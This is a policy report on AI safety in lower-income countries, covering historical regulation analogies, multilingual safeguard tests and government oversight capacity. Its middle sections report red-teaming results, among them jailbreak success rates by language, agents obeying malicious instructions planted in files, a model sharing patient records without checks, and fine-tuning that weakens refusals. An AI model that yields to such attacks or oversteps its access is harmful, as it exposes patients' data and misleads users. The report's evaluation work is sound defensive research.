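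Exporting countries have been slow to act. In July 2023, the European Commission proposed a ban on exporting unroadworthy cars, and the EU's member governments gave final approval in June 2026 (Resource Media, *EU Council adopts regulation on vehicle circularity and end-of-life treatment*, 2026). The ban starts five years after the new rules take effect (European Circular Economy Stakeholder Platform, *European Parliament approves new rules for a more circular EU automotive industry*), so these cars can keep leaving Europe until about 2031. A United Nations working group was still preparing minimum rules in November 2025 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Safer and cleaner used and new vehicles for low- and middle-income countries*, 2025).

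### Medicines and airlines

In 1937 a medicine containing diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 Americans. The next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The same solvent killed dozens of Nigerian children in 1990, and Nigeria set up a national drug regulator in 1993. In 2008 and 2009, teething syrup contaminated with the solvent killed more than 80 children there. By then the poison was known and the rule and the regulator existed, but nobody stopped the batch in time.

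The World Health Organization grades medicines regulators on four levels of maturity. At level 1 a country has some elements of regulation, and at level 3 it has a stable system that works well. In 2018 Tanzania became the first African country to reach level 3. Nigeria followed in 2022, 29 years after founding its regulator. That same year, contaminated cough syrup from India killed about 70 children in the Gambia, which had no laboratory that could test for the poison. Medicines are hard to police because each batch may differ from the last and a bad one often looks, tastes and smells like a good one.

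Aviation had common standards almost from the start of mass air travel. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, governments agreed to follow international rules and supervise their own airlines, but for decades hardly anyone checked whether they were doing so. In 1992, after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, the United States began assessing the regulators of countries whose airlines flew there. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets the standards, made its audits mandatory in 1999, 55 years after the convention.

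Both the American and the UN programme examine a country's system of supervision rather than individual aircraft or airlines. They check whether the country has suitable laws, enough qualified inspectors and a way to correct the faults they find. The United States downgraded the Philippines in January 2008, which prevented Philippine airlines from adding American routes until April 2014. India lost its top rating in January 2014, hired more inspectors and regained it in April 2015. In both countries, weak oversight hurt airlines that wanted to expand, and those airlines had more influence to get it fixed than patients at a rural clinic usually have.

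### The Bataan nuclear plant

Technology imported from a country with strict regulators can still pose a risk that none of them has assessed. In 1976 the Philippines began building a nuclear power station in Bataan, west of Manila, with a reactor from the American company Westinghouse. A similar Westinghouse reactor at Krško, in present-day Slovenia, has produced electricity since the early 1980s. But the Bataan site was on the slopes of a dormant volcano, in a region with frequent earthquakes.

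The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved the export in 1980. It had the expertise to judge the site but decided not to consider the dangers to people living near the plant, because these were a matter for the Philippine government. The Philippine agency with authority over nuclear safety had little independence, since it also promoted nuclear power and President Ferdinand Marcos strongly supported the project.

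A new government shelved the plant in 1986, soon after the Chernobyl disaster and before it was fueled. It had cost more than $2 billion, and Filipinos finished paying for it in 2007. The case shows how an exporter's approval can leave out risks that depend on where the buyer uses the product, although engineers still disagree about how dangerous the site was.

### Why some rules travelled faster

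The table compares dates from these cases. The early countries were not always the very first to act.

| Case | In use from | Rule in an early country | Rule in a later country | Enforcement in the later country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur from coal plants | 1880s | 1970, Japan and US | After 1990 in most poorer countries | Not measured |
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1980 or 1986, Japan | By 2006, sub-Saharan Africa | Almost at once |
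| Medicines | Before 1900 | 1938, US | 1993, Nigeria | 2022 (WHO level 3) |
| Airline supervision | 1910s | 1944, by treaty | Same treaty, Philippines | Inadequate in 2008, restored by 2014 |
| Used heavy vehicles | Early 1900s | No export standard yet | 25 African countries | Complete in only four |

The ban on leaded petrol spread fast because most of the work took place before the fuel reached drivers. A ministry had to deal with a few refiners and importers instead of persuading millions of motorists or inspecting their cars, and a laboratory could test whether the fuel complied. Used vehicles are much harder to regulate because they differ and an inspector has to examine each one. Safety built into a product helps most when the buyer can't easily remove it and local conditions don't undo it. A single tank of leaded petrol can ruin a catalytic converter, so countries couldn't get the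 full benefit of cleaner cars until they had cleaner fuel.

Someone with influence also had to gain from the rule. Exporting carmakers gained from emission standards and airlines from passing audits, but few companies profit when a government tests cough syrup. Where local companies gained nothing, outside support helped, as in the campaign against leaded petrol. Audits were most effective when failing them meant losing access to a valuable market.

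A low price also helped, but it was only part of the explanation. Testing a batch of syrup costs far less than building a scrubber, yet many countries limited sulphur before they could reliably prevent the sale of poisoned medicine. A government can enforce a sulphur limit at a few dozen power plants, but a medicines regulator has to keep testing products from many suppliers for as long as people take them.

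### How far the comparison with AI goes

Several of these rules were easy to copy because they relied on an agreed measure of danger, which AI lacks. A government can set a sulphur limit in milligrams per cubic metre or ban lead, and inspectors in any country can check compliance. No comparable unit exists for bad medical advice or for a model's usefulness to a fraudster. Researchers still disagree about which AI hazards matter most, and rich countries took decades to reach agreement on lead.

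AI also has no equivalent of the scrubber. The same scrubbers work in Manila and Pittsburgh, after some adjustment for the local coal, because the chemistry of sulphur dioxide is the same in both places. But whether a chatbot's safeguard works depends on the language, the users and the task. The Nigerian medical tool that recommended too many laboratory tests had a fault of this kind, and, as at Bataan, approval abroad would not have revealed it.

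Software also changes faster than rules designed for machines can easily follow. A car model keeps the frame that passed its crash test for as long as the factory makes it, but a provider can change a hosted AI model the week after an inspector approves it. A ten-year delay, which was short for leaded petrol, would be longer than the time since the transformer design was published. Regular audits of regulators and providers, as in aviation, would suit AI better than a single test before sale.

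In other ways AI is easier to control. A few companies provide and update most hosted models, much as a few refineries supply a country's petrol. Open-weight models are more like used cars, which may be years old and are no longer under their maker's control. A country that relies on both will probably find it much easier to enforce rules for hosted models.

Commercial pressure for AI rules will probably vary by country. Indian or Philippine companies that sell software abroad may want their own governments to match foreign AI rules, as exporting carmakers did with car rules. Most lower-income countries mainly import AI and have small markets, so they have neither a strong export lobby nor much power over foreign suppliers.

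If lower-income countries take about ten years to use AI as heavily as rich countries do now, and their safety rules lag by as long as African bans on leaded petrol lagged the American ban, the rules would arrive at about the time they were most needed. But this assumes that rich countries have already settled on good rules, which they have not. If enforcement then took as long as it did for Nigerian medicines, it would be decades before anyone could reliably remove a dangerous AI tool from clinics in lower-income countries.

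## Which safeguards come with an AI model, and do they work in other languages?

A Kiswahili health-advice service that runs on a hosted model gets the model's trained refusals and the provider's filters. A service that runs on an open-weight model gets only the refusals, which the service's developer may accidentally weaken. In both cases, someone local has to add treatment guidelines, checks by health workers and a way to report mistakes. The safeguards that come with a model often work less well in languages other than English, although the gap is small for some models and very large for others.

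### Four places for a safeguard

Suppose a company in Nairobi runs the service, and patients text it their symptoms. The table groups the service's possible safeguards by where they are located.

| Where it sits | Example in the Kiswahili service | With a hosted model | With an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's training | Refusing to recommend a dangerous dose | Automatic | Automatic, but easy to weaken or remove |
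| On the provider's servers | Filters and monitoring for misuse | Automatic | Missing unless the company builds its own |
| In the local product | A Kiswahili filter, national treatment guidelines | Built locally | Built locally |
| In the user's institution | A nurse who checks advice before a patient acts on it | Built locally | Built locally |

Developers train refusals into a model by showing it examples of good and bad responses and rewarding the good ones. These refusals become part of the model's parameters, so they go wherever the model goes. Filters and monitoring are separate software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same parameters but different safeguards. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block some high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these in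 Mythos 5.1 for organisations it has vetted. Neither version is open-weight, but anyone who obtained the parameters would not get these filters.

A provider can also change a filter for all its customers at once. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a biology question could make Fable 5 switch to a less capable model, and an August 2026 update cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. The change affected everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results. A Kiswahili service built on Fable 5 would have received the update without any work by its developers in Nairobi. Before the update, though, its patients might have received weaker answers to such questions because of a filter meant to stop people making biological weapons.

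Some of a provider's safeguards come only with its own app. Anthropic found that its model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions it is given on claude.ai. A company that builds a product on a hosted model normally writes its own instructions, so it has to write the safety instructions too.

Users can deliberately remove an open-weight model's refusals, but developers can also weaken them accidentally. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies, including a 2025 experiment in which further training on a new language weakened a model's safeguards even though the training data were harmless. A company that downloads a model and trains it to improve its Kiswahili therefore needs to retest the model's refusals.

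The local company can put its own filter between the patient and the model. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* describes a trial for a humanitarian service that used any-guardrail, free software for choosing and configuring such filters. The company also has to supply facts that a foreign provider is unlikely to have, such as which malaria drugs the health ministry recommends and which clinic is open at night. The clinics that use the service must decide who checks its advice and who is responsible when that advice is wrong.

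### Why protection weakens outside English

A model learns most of its languages in pretraining, when it processes huge amounts of text. Mustafa and Wu explain that safety training comes later and covers fewer languages. A model may therefore be able to answer a dangerous question in Swahili without having learned to refuse it in that language. They cite a benchmark on which safety scores averaged 55.85% in Chinese and 46.15% in Swahili.

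In 2023 and 2024, researchers found that models' safeguards failed far more often in low-resource languages. One study reviewed by Lemofouet and colleagues found that the risk of harmful content was about three times as high as in high-resource languages. Newer tests show much more variation between models. Some are now almost as safe in African languages as in English, while others' safety scores drop by more than half.

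### The joint multilingual test

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest official test of safeguards by language. Government testing bodies from several countries, led by Singapore's, tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Kiswahili and nine other languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

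The English set had 699 prompts in five harm categories. Of these, 251 tried to override the model's instructions or safeguards, which the testers called jailbreaking, and 148 concerned privacy. Violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property violations had 100 each. The testers included some harmless prompts to see whether the models could tell the difference. The testing bodies translated more than 6,000 prompts into the other nine languages, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the results. A third model graded the responses as acceptable or unacceptable. Human reviewers then graded them too, and their judgement took precedence.

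Vij and colleagues found that, on average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but they do not say which model was which. Results were usually slightly worse in other languages than in English, though every language stayed within about 10–15% of it. Japanese and Mandarin, which are not low-resource languages, also scored below English.

The gaps in some categories were larger than the averages suggest. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest, and at least one of the models gave an acceptable response only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. In the Japanese team's run, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the rates were 33% in Japanese and 23% in English. Safeguards for intellectual property were strongest in most languages. Privacy safeguards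 worked less well in English than in other languages, and the English results trailed the best non-English result by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

In Kiswahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 percentage points within a category. For a company in Nairobi, the choice of model could therefore affect safety more than the choice between Kiswahili and English. Kenyan reviewers also found problems that an English test would have missed. Some responses mixed Kiswahili with English, repeated the question or answered a different one. In some cases, a model clearly refused in English but gave part of the harmful information in Kiswahili before refusing.

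Both models had similar problems in Telugu, which has tens of millions of speakers in southern India. One gave more than 75% of its Telugu responses in English, and both sometimes mixed the two languages or produced unrelated text. The Canadian team that reviewed the models was surprised that they hardly ever replied that they didn't understand the language. The team considered such a reply the safest response from a model that nobody had rigorously tested in Telugu.

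### Automated grading

Checking thousands of responses by hand is expensive, so developers increasingly use another model to grade them. In the joint test, the model's grades differed from the human ones by more than 5% in six of the ten languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%).

A grader can agree with humans on most responses and still miss many of the unacceptable ones, because most responses are acceptable and therefore easy to grade. The Japanese team published detailed results for 400 responses from each of two models. The grader and the humans agreed on whether a response was acceptable in 93% of these 800 cases. But the grader missed 59 of the 111 responses that the humans judged unacceptable, or 53%. It never rejected a response that the humans accepted. A regulator could use such a grader to find some bad responses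 quickly, but not to certify that a product is safe.

The disagreements were most often about responses that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The grader often accepted these because of the warning. It also made simple language mistakes, such as recording that the model had not refused in one Kiswahili response that began with the words for "Sorry, I can't".

Kiswahili was not among the six languages where human reviewers and automated grades disagreed more than 5% of the time. The Japanese team notes that the reviewers could see the automated grades while they worked. This may have influenced them, so the true rate of disagreement may be higher.

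### The follow-up test of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, such as opening a file or sending an email. The health service might use one to book appointments or update patients' records. An agent can do harm directly, without a person acting on its advice.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a second test by the same group of countries. It covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in English and eight other languages, again including Kiswahili and Telugu. Two agents, one running on a large closed model and the other on a smaller open-weight model, each got a set of simulated tools and 156 tasks per language.

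Some tasks were openly malicious, and the agent passed by refusing them. In others, the user wanted something harmless, but a file or website the agent opened contained a malicious instruction, which the agent had to ignore. The rest were harmless requests that needed some care, for example because two people in the address book had the same name. The table gives the number of Kiswahili tasks each agent passed.

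| Type of task | Large closed model | Smaller open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious request | 31 of 93 | 12 of 93 |
| Harmless request, malicious instruction in the material | 30 of 38 | 12 of 38 |
| Harmless request that needs care | 18 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| All tasks | 79 of 156 (51%) | 31 of 156 (20%) |

Across all languages, the closed model's pass rate averaged about 46% and the open-weight model's about 23%. In Kiswahili, the closed model did slightly better than its average. The models' combined pass rate was about 35% in Kiswahili and 40% in English, but the difference between the two models in Kiswahili was six times as large as that difference between the languages. Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern by language once they separated the results by model and type of task.

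The closed model did better, but it was also larger, so its result does not prove that closed models are safer. The Korean team tested several open-weight models of different sizes and found that larger ones usually passed more tasks. The samples were also small. With 156 tasks, chance alone can move a pass rate near 50% by about eight points in either direction.

An agent could fail a task without causing harm, either by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to carry it out. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed for technical reasons. But some of the Kiswahili failures would be serious in a clinic. The closed model agreed to share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had consented. The Nairobi company could prevent this by making the software require authorisation before it opens a record, regardless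 of the model's output.

Automated grading worked even less well for agents. Two models graded the results, and for Kiswahili they disagreed with human reviewers on about 40% of tasks and were usually more lenient. In one case they classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

### Ten African languages

Both joint tests included only one African language. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) covered ten in *AFRIGUARD*: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. For each language, they had a chatbot write scenarios set in a country where people speak it, then two harmless and two harmful requests per scenario. Native speakers checked whether the scenarios were realistic, labelled the requests and corrected the machine translations. The test set has about 1,000 requests per language, each with an English version.

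Azime and colleagues examined how ten models responded. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the responses for safety and language quality, and people checked a sample of its scores. The table shows six of the ten models, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The first two models are closed and the rest are open-weight.

| Model | Safety in English | Safety in African languages | Language quality in African languages |
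|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 46.8 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 77.4 | 55.1 | 46.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 66.9 | 47.1 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 8.4 |

The closed models' safety scores fell by only two and five points in African languages. All eight open-weight models dropped at least 19 points, and Llama 3.1 8B dropped 44. This matters for lower-income countries because small open-weight models are the most affordable for a clinic or start-up to run. Model size probably explains part of the gap, as in the agent test. The scores may also favour GPT-5.6 Luna, since a model from the same family was used for scoring.

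AfriqueQwen is a version of the Chinese model Qwen that researchers adapted to African languages. The 9-billion-parameter version was the best open-weight model at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in the ten languages, but its responses scored only 55 for safety. A model can recognise a harmful request and still respond badly to it, so developers have to test both skills.

### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

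*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. The requests fell equally into hate and abuse, harmful instructions, political manipulation, and cultural stereotypes. More than half were new and based on Nigerian situations. Humans alone judged harm and comprehension, with two native speakers per language grading the responses and a third person settling disagreements.

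In the table, "harmful" is the share of all requests that produced a harmful response, and "understood" is the share that the reviewers thought the model had understood.

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Pidgin | Harmful, Yoruba | Refused, English | Refused, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60% | 48% | 25% | 5% | 0% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 12% | 6% | 69% | 55% | 92% |
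| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 23% | 41% | 47% | 1% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 38% | 0% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 46% | 11% | 21% | 0% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 28% | 1% | 34% | 1% | 8% |

Four of the six models produced more harmful responses in Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, than in English. Pidgin requests involving cultural stereotypes had the highest rate of harmful responses, at 44%. Only two models produced more harmful responses in Yoruba than in English. The average rate across the six models fell from 26% in English to 19% in Yoruba, although refusals almost disappeared in every model except Gemini.

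Anyanwu and colleagues calculated each percentage from about 120 responses, a 30% sample, so differences of a few points mean little. Their measure of understanding is also rough. Reviewers judged that GPT-4o mini understood 72% of the Yoruba requests but only 50% of the English ones, which is hard to believe. It refused 47% of the English requests, and reviewers may have mistaken short refusals for a failure to understand. But they judged that Qwen3 understood 99% of requests in English and 8% in Yoruba, a gap much too large for such mistakes to explain.

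### How a lack of understanding can look safe

Qwen3 had the best safety result in Yoruba because it understood so little of the language. Many tests count a gibberish reply to a dangerous question as a success because it gives no dangerous information, even though the model has not refused. Azime and colleagues call such replies "incidental non-assistance" and found them often in African languages.

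A simple formula shows the effect:

share of harmful responses = share of requests understood × share of those that get a harmful response

Suppose a model understands 10% of harmful requests in some language and gives a harmful response to half of those, for an overall rate of 5%. Another model understands every request and gives a harmful response to 10% of them. The first model looks twice as safe, although it is five times as likely to give a harmful response to a request it understands. If its developer improves the first model so that it understands 90% of requests, but does nothing about safety, its overall rate of harmful responses rises from 5% to 45%.

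The formula leaves out harmful responses to requests that a model did not understand. For example, Llama 3.1 8B understood only 8% of the Yoruba requests, but 11% of its responses were harmful. It sometimes repeated the request word for word, and may have repeated insults this way.

A low rate of harmful responses from the Kiswahili service is therefore reassuring only if the model also answers ordinary questions well. A mother who asks about a child's fever and gets an irrelevant paragraph may lose hours before she goes to a clinic. In the joint test, many Telugu responses counted as harmless only because they had nothing to do with the question, and the reviewer asked whether they might be more dangerous in real use than the label suggested.

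### The West African benchmark

Counting refusals can also make a model look less safe than it is. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026 and found that it refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. The languages rank in the same order by how much digital text Faruna believes is available in each.

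The drop is large, but its exact size is uncertain. Faruna used only 14 prompts per language, so a single response changes a language's rate by about seven percentage points. The English prompts were more direct than the others, which may have made them easier to recognise as harmful. A program identified refusals mainly by searching for English phrases such as "cannot assist", so it could have missed a polite refusal in Hausa.

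A response that isn't a refusal may also be harmless. In Anyanwu and colleagues' study, an earlier Gemini model refused 55% of the Yoruba requests, the same share that Faruna found, but human reviewers judged only 6% of its responses harmful. The two studies used different requests, but they suggest that harmful responses can increase much less than refusals fall.

### Filters that a local developer can add

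If a model's own refusals are unreliable in Kiswahili, the company can add a filter that checks each message, but many existing filters would be of little use. Azime and colleagues tested several on harmless and harmful requests in the ten African languages. Nearly half of the filters scored 53.1% or less on F1, a measure that falls when a filter misses harm and when it raises false alarms. Random guessing would score around 50%, because about half the requests were harmful. Some filters mostly missed harmful requests, while others blocked too many harmless ones. In a health service, blocking harmless requests could prevent patients from asking about overdoses or sexual health.

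They then trained their own filter, AfroXLMR-Guard, which has 270 million parameters, compared with 9 billion for Google's ShieldGemma filter. It was competitive with ShieldGemma at recognising harmful requests and naming the type of harm. AfroXLMR-Guard needs far less computing power, so a start-up or clinic could run it on cheap hardware.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, for two reasons. ShieldGemma averaged only 53.1% at recognising harmful requests in African languages, which is a low standard to match. The small filter also had an advantage because its training data came from the same process as the test. The test scenarios were new, but their style matched the training data. The filter may do worse on real messages, which can contain spelling mistakes and mix Kiswahili, English and slang.

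Filters made for a particular region have worked well there. A review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes SEALGuard, a filter for South-East Asian languages that stopped 48% more harmful requests than the widely used Llama Guard. Developers in Singapore found that their filter worked worse when trained on literal translations than on local data. The review also mentions a cheaper option for companies without local data, which is to translate messages into English and check them with an English filter. For most low-resource languages, this detected toxic language better than using a multilingual filter directly.

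More training can improve the model itself, but a method that works for one model may not work for another. Azime and colleagues trained a small open-weight model called Tiny Aya Earth on their examples of good responses and refusals. Its score for recognising harmful requests in African languages rose from 75.5% to 86.8%, and its responses became safer and clearer. The same method helped a version of AfriqueQwen mainly in English and made it worse at identifying the type of harm.

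### From test scores to harm in use

Most of these tests began with English prompts, and translation can change what a prompt means. The Malay team in the joint test found that a request to "forge" handwriting had become a request to "copy" it, which is much less suspicious. Some of the Telugu prompts came from English translations of Japanese originals, so any mistake in the English carried over.

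A correctly translated prompt can still be a bad test. In one Cantonese prompt, copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* counted as a copyright violation, but the copyright has expired in Canada, where the reviewers were. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, therefore suggests that testers may need to adapt prompts to local norms. For a health service, this could mean asking about traditional remedies that an English test omits. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B, answering in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people.

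The choice of models also limits this evidence. The joint multilingual test used no closed models, and the agent test used one. The multilingual test took place around the beginning of 2025, and developers have since replaced both of its models. It is also unclear which Mistral model the testers used, because they give its size as 20 to 30 billion parameters and Mistral Large has more than 100 billion. Anyanwu and colleagues tested two small closed models that are also out of date. The AfriGuard results for closed models are the most recent and the most encouraging, but only two such models had their responses scored, and neither is among the most capable available at the end of 2026.

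None of these studies tracked whether people who used a model came to harm. The tests also consist mostly of malicious requests, which are probably rare in a health service. As an invented example, suppose the Kiswahili service receives 100,000 messages a month, of which ten are malicious. If the model gives a harmful response to 20% of the malicious messages, that is two harmful responses a month. If it also gives dangerously wrong advice in response to 1% of the honest questions, that is about 1,000 more. A company that tested only whether the model refuses malicious requests would miss those 1,000.

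## Can governments in lower-income countries oversee AI?

Governments in lower-income countries can stop a use of AI that is easy to see and clearly breaks an existing law, and several have done so. Few can test whether an AI system is accurate and safe, and fewer can make a foreign developer change its system. Most have some relevant law, usually on data protection, but they lack money, technical staff and influence over suppliers.

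### How EU rules reach other countries

The spread of EU rules abroad, known as the Brussels effect, takes two forms. In the de jure form, other governments pass laws that resemble the EU's, for political reasons or to keep access to the European market. In the de facto form, multinational companies follow the strictest rules, often the EU's, everywhere they operate, without any action by other governments, because following one set of rules is cheaper than following several.

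Data protection is the usual example of the de jure form. Many countries have modelled their rules on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (Okolo and Raji, 2026, *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*). Almost all of the 121 economies in a World Bank database have a data protection law, but just over a third require organisations to tell people when an automated system makes a decision about them.

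With AI, the de facto Brussels effect, in which companies follow European rules worldwide, should work best for precautions that developers take before they release a model. A developer that removes dangerous material from its training data to satisfy European regulators is unlikely to train a separate, unfiltered model for Zambia. But a lender can easily have a person review automated loan decisions in Paris and not in Lusaka. European law also gives a developer little reason to correct a fault that appears only in Chichewa.

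### AI laws outside the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, such as subliminal manipulation, and imposes strict duties on high-risk uses in areas such as health, finance, employment and law enforcement. It imposes lighter duties or none on other uses.

By mid-2026, the World Bank counted six economies outside the EU with AI laws that apply across all sectors.

| Economy | Income group since July 2026 | Year of law | Comparison with the EU's law |
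|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | High | 2025 | Very different: no penalties, relies on naming offenders and on existing sector laws |
| South Korea | High | 2025 | Similar duties for high-risk sectors, but no banned uses |
| Taiwan | High | 2025 | Mostly principles, with risk categories left for later |
| Kazakhstan | Upper-middle | 2025 | Same risk tiers, plus extra duties for highly autonomous systems |
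| Viet Nam | Upper-middle | 2025 | Similar risk tiers |
| Uzbekistan | Lower-middle | 2026 | Mainly amendments to existing laws |

Uzbekistan is the only lower-income country in the table, although Viet Nam was still lower-income when it passed its law. The count also depends on what qualifies as a cross-sector law. The World Bank leaves out Peru, which passed a law to promote AI in 2023 and added detailed rules in 2025. Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Nigeria were debating cross-sector laws in 2026.

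The British think tank Chatham House concludes that the Brussels effect has not yet appeared in AI. It says many governments that might have copied the EU have instead moved away from binding rules, turned to regional bodies or sought closer relations with the United States or China. This conclusion is too strong, given the laws in Kazakhstan, South Korea and Viet Nam. But three laws in two years is a slow start compared with the spread of data protection laws, and none of the three countries is in Africa or South Asia.

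African proposals differ considerably from the EU's law. Okolo and Raji describe a Nigerian bill, one of four that the House of Representatives combined and advanced to a second reading in December 2024. It requires risk assessments but does not sort AI systems by level of risk. A Kenyan bill from 2023 would create a professional society for AI and robotics and require licences, but critics say it has no effective means of enforcement. The African Union's non-binding 2024 strategy groups risks by the kind of harm they cause, including damage to the environment and to African values, whereas the EU groups them by severity.

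Okolo and Raji also report that copying the EU is commonly criticised because its rules assume social norms, economic conditions and an ability to enforce that many countries lack. An EU-style law for high-risk AI needs technical standards, organisations that can assess products against them, and inspectors who can find products that fail. Building those institutions takes years, although a parliament can copy the law's text in a few months.

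### The EU's delay

In June 2026, EU governments approved a delay to most duties for high-risk AI. Stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now have until December 2027 to comply instead of August 2026. AI built into products such as medical devices has until August 2028. Some transparency duties still took effect in August 2026.

Countries that want to copy the EU's law cannot yet study how the EU enforces its high-risk rules, as late adopters usually can, because the EU has delayed those rules and enforcement has not begun. South Korea's law took effect in January 2026, so the country is applying a version of these rules almost two years before the EU, although it has postponed fines for at least a year.

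The delay also weakens the de facto Brussels effect, since companies have little reason to extend a compliance system worldwide before they need it in Europe. The delayed duties are the ones most relevant to a clinic or a bank. The EU's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models began in 2025, but they do not require anyone to check how a particular hospital uses a model.

The reasons for the delay are also relevant to poorer countries. Industry lobbied for it and politicians worried about competitiveness, but technical standards and official guidance were also late, and member states found the law complicated to put into practice. If rich countries with experienced regulators needed more time, a ministry with a handful of lawyers would probably need much more. But a government that has not yet passed a law can now wait to see which parts of the EU's law work. More than 40 civil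 society groups objected to the wider package of changes, partly because they thought it weakened protection for fundamental rights.

### Strategies and agencies

A national AI strategy is a much weaker commitment than a law, but few of the poorest countries have even that. By mid-2026, more than 80 countries had published a strategy. According to the Rwandan news site KT Press, citing the World Bank, Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have done so. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* lists a 2024 strategy for Ethiopia, so the World Bank probably doesn't count Ethiopia as low-income. The OECD names 17 African countries that had adopted a strategy by April 2026, about a third of the continent's countries.

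More than half of the 20 African countries scored in *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) had published or drafted an AI strategy, but only a fraction had attached a budget, a law or a way to monitor progress. The twelve-point scale covers policy documents, institutions, funding, legal grounding and monitoring. Egypt and Ethiopia scored highest.

Specialised AI agencies are also rare in the poorest countries. The World Bank found one in 10% of low-income countries (two of 20), 29% of lower-middle-income countries, 24% of upper-middle-income countries and 39% of high-income countries. These figures are an imperfect measure of oversight, because an AI agency may exist mainly to attract investment, and a country without one can leave oversight to its health and banking regulators, as Singapore largely does.

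Income only partly determines how well a government prepares for AI. World Bank researchers found that some countries scored much higher on an index of AI preparedness than expected given their economies. However, the index combines regulation with infrastructure, skills and innovation, so a high score does not show that a regulator can investigate a company.

### Laws and enforcement in 53 economies

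The best international comparison of law and enforcement covers data protection rather than AI as a whole. In 2025 the World Bank assessed 53 economies on their laws, their institutions (including the regulator's staff, budget and powers), and their implementation and enforcement. For enforcement, it looked for evidence that the regulator had used its powers.

The World Bank's *Global Regulations, Institutional Development, and Market Authorities Perspective Toolkit (GRIDMAP)* (2025) explains the scoring. Regulators complete a survey about their own practices, and World Bank staff check the answers. Each of the three areas then gets a score between 0 and 1. With simpler letters, the formula is:

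score = 0.8P + 0.2M

P is the share of available points the country earned, and M is the share of practices on which it met a minimum standard. Both give more weight to practices the World Bank considers more important. Meeting the minimum on a practice always requires at least half of that practice's points.

The second term penalises uneven performance. Suppose all practices have equal weight and the minimum for each is half the points. A country that earns half the points on every practice scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. A country with full points on half the practices and none on the rest scores 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Penalising unevenness makes sense because strong powers to investigate are of little use to a regulator that can never impose a penalty.

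Every income group, including high-income countries, fell below the minimum for implementation and enforcement, even where the laws were robust.

Self-assessment is the main weakness of this method. World Bank staff can check a law by reading it, but verifying how often a regulator inspects companies is harder. A regulator may exaggerate its work to look competent or understate it to get a larger budget. The 53 economies are concentrated in Europe and Central Asia, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa, so the results provide little evidence about India, Pakistan or Bangladesh. Even a good data protection office may be unable to judge medical advice from a chatbot.

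### Regulators' budgets

The World Bank also asked data protection authorities whether they had enough money to handle complaints, investigate, hire staff and provide training. In low-income countries, 43% strongly disagreed, compared with 15% in high-income countries.

These percentages probably represent few authorities. The assessment covered 53 economies, and there are only 25 low-income countries. If seven authorities in low-income countries answered, for example, the 43% would represent three that strongly disagreed. The question also combines four activities and asks for an opinion, so the answers may depend on how much a regulator wants to do as well as on the size of its budget.

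Actual budgets are less subjective. The Global Privacy Assembly's *2023 GPA Census* (2024) found that most of the data protection authorities it surveyed had less than $1 million for this work, although some had more than $10 million. The assembly's members come from rich and poor countries, and most reported larger budgets than in 2022.

A budget of $1 million has to pay for everything from answering complaints to taking companies to court. The chips needed to run Kimi K3 would cost roughly $480,000, almost half of that budget. Britain committed £100 million over two years when it founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, which is more than fifty times as much per year. The institute tests advanced models and has no duty to handle the public's complaints.

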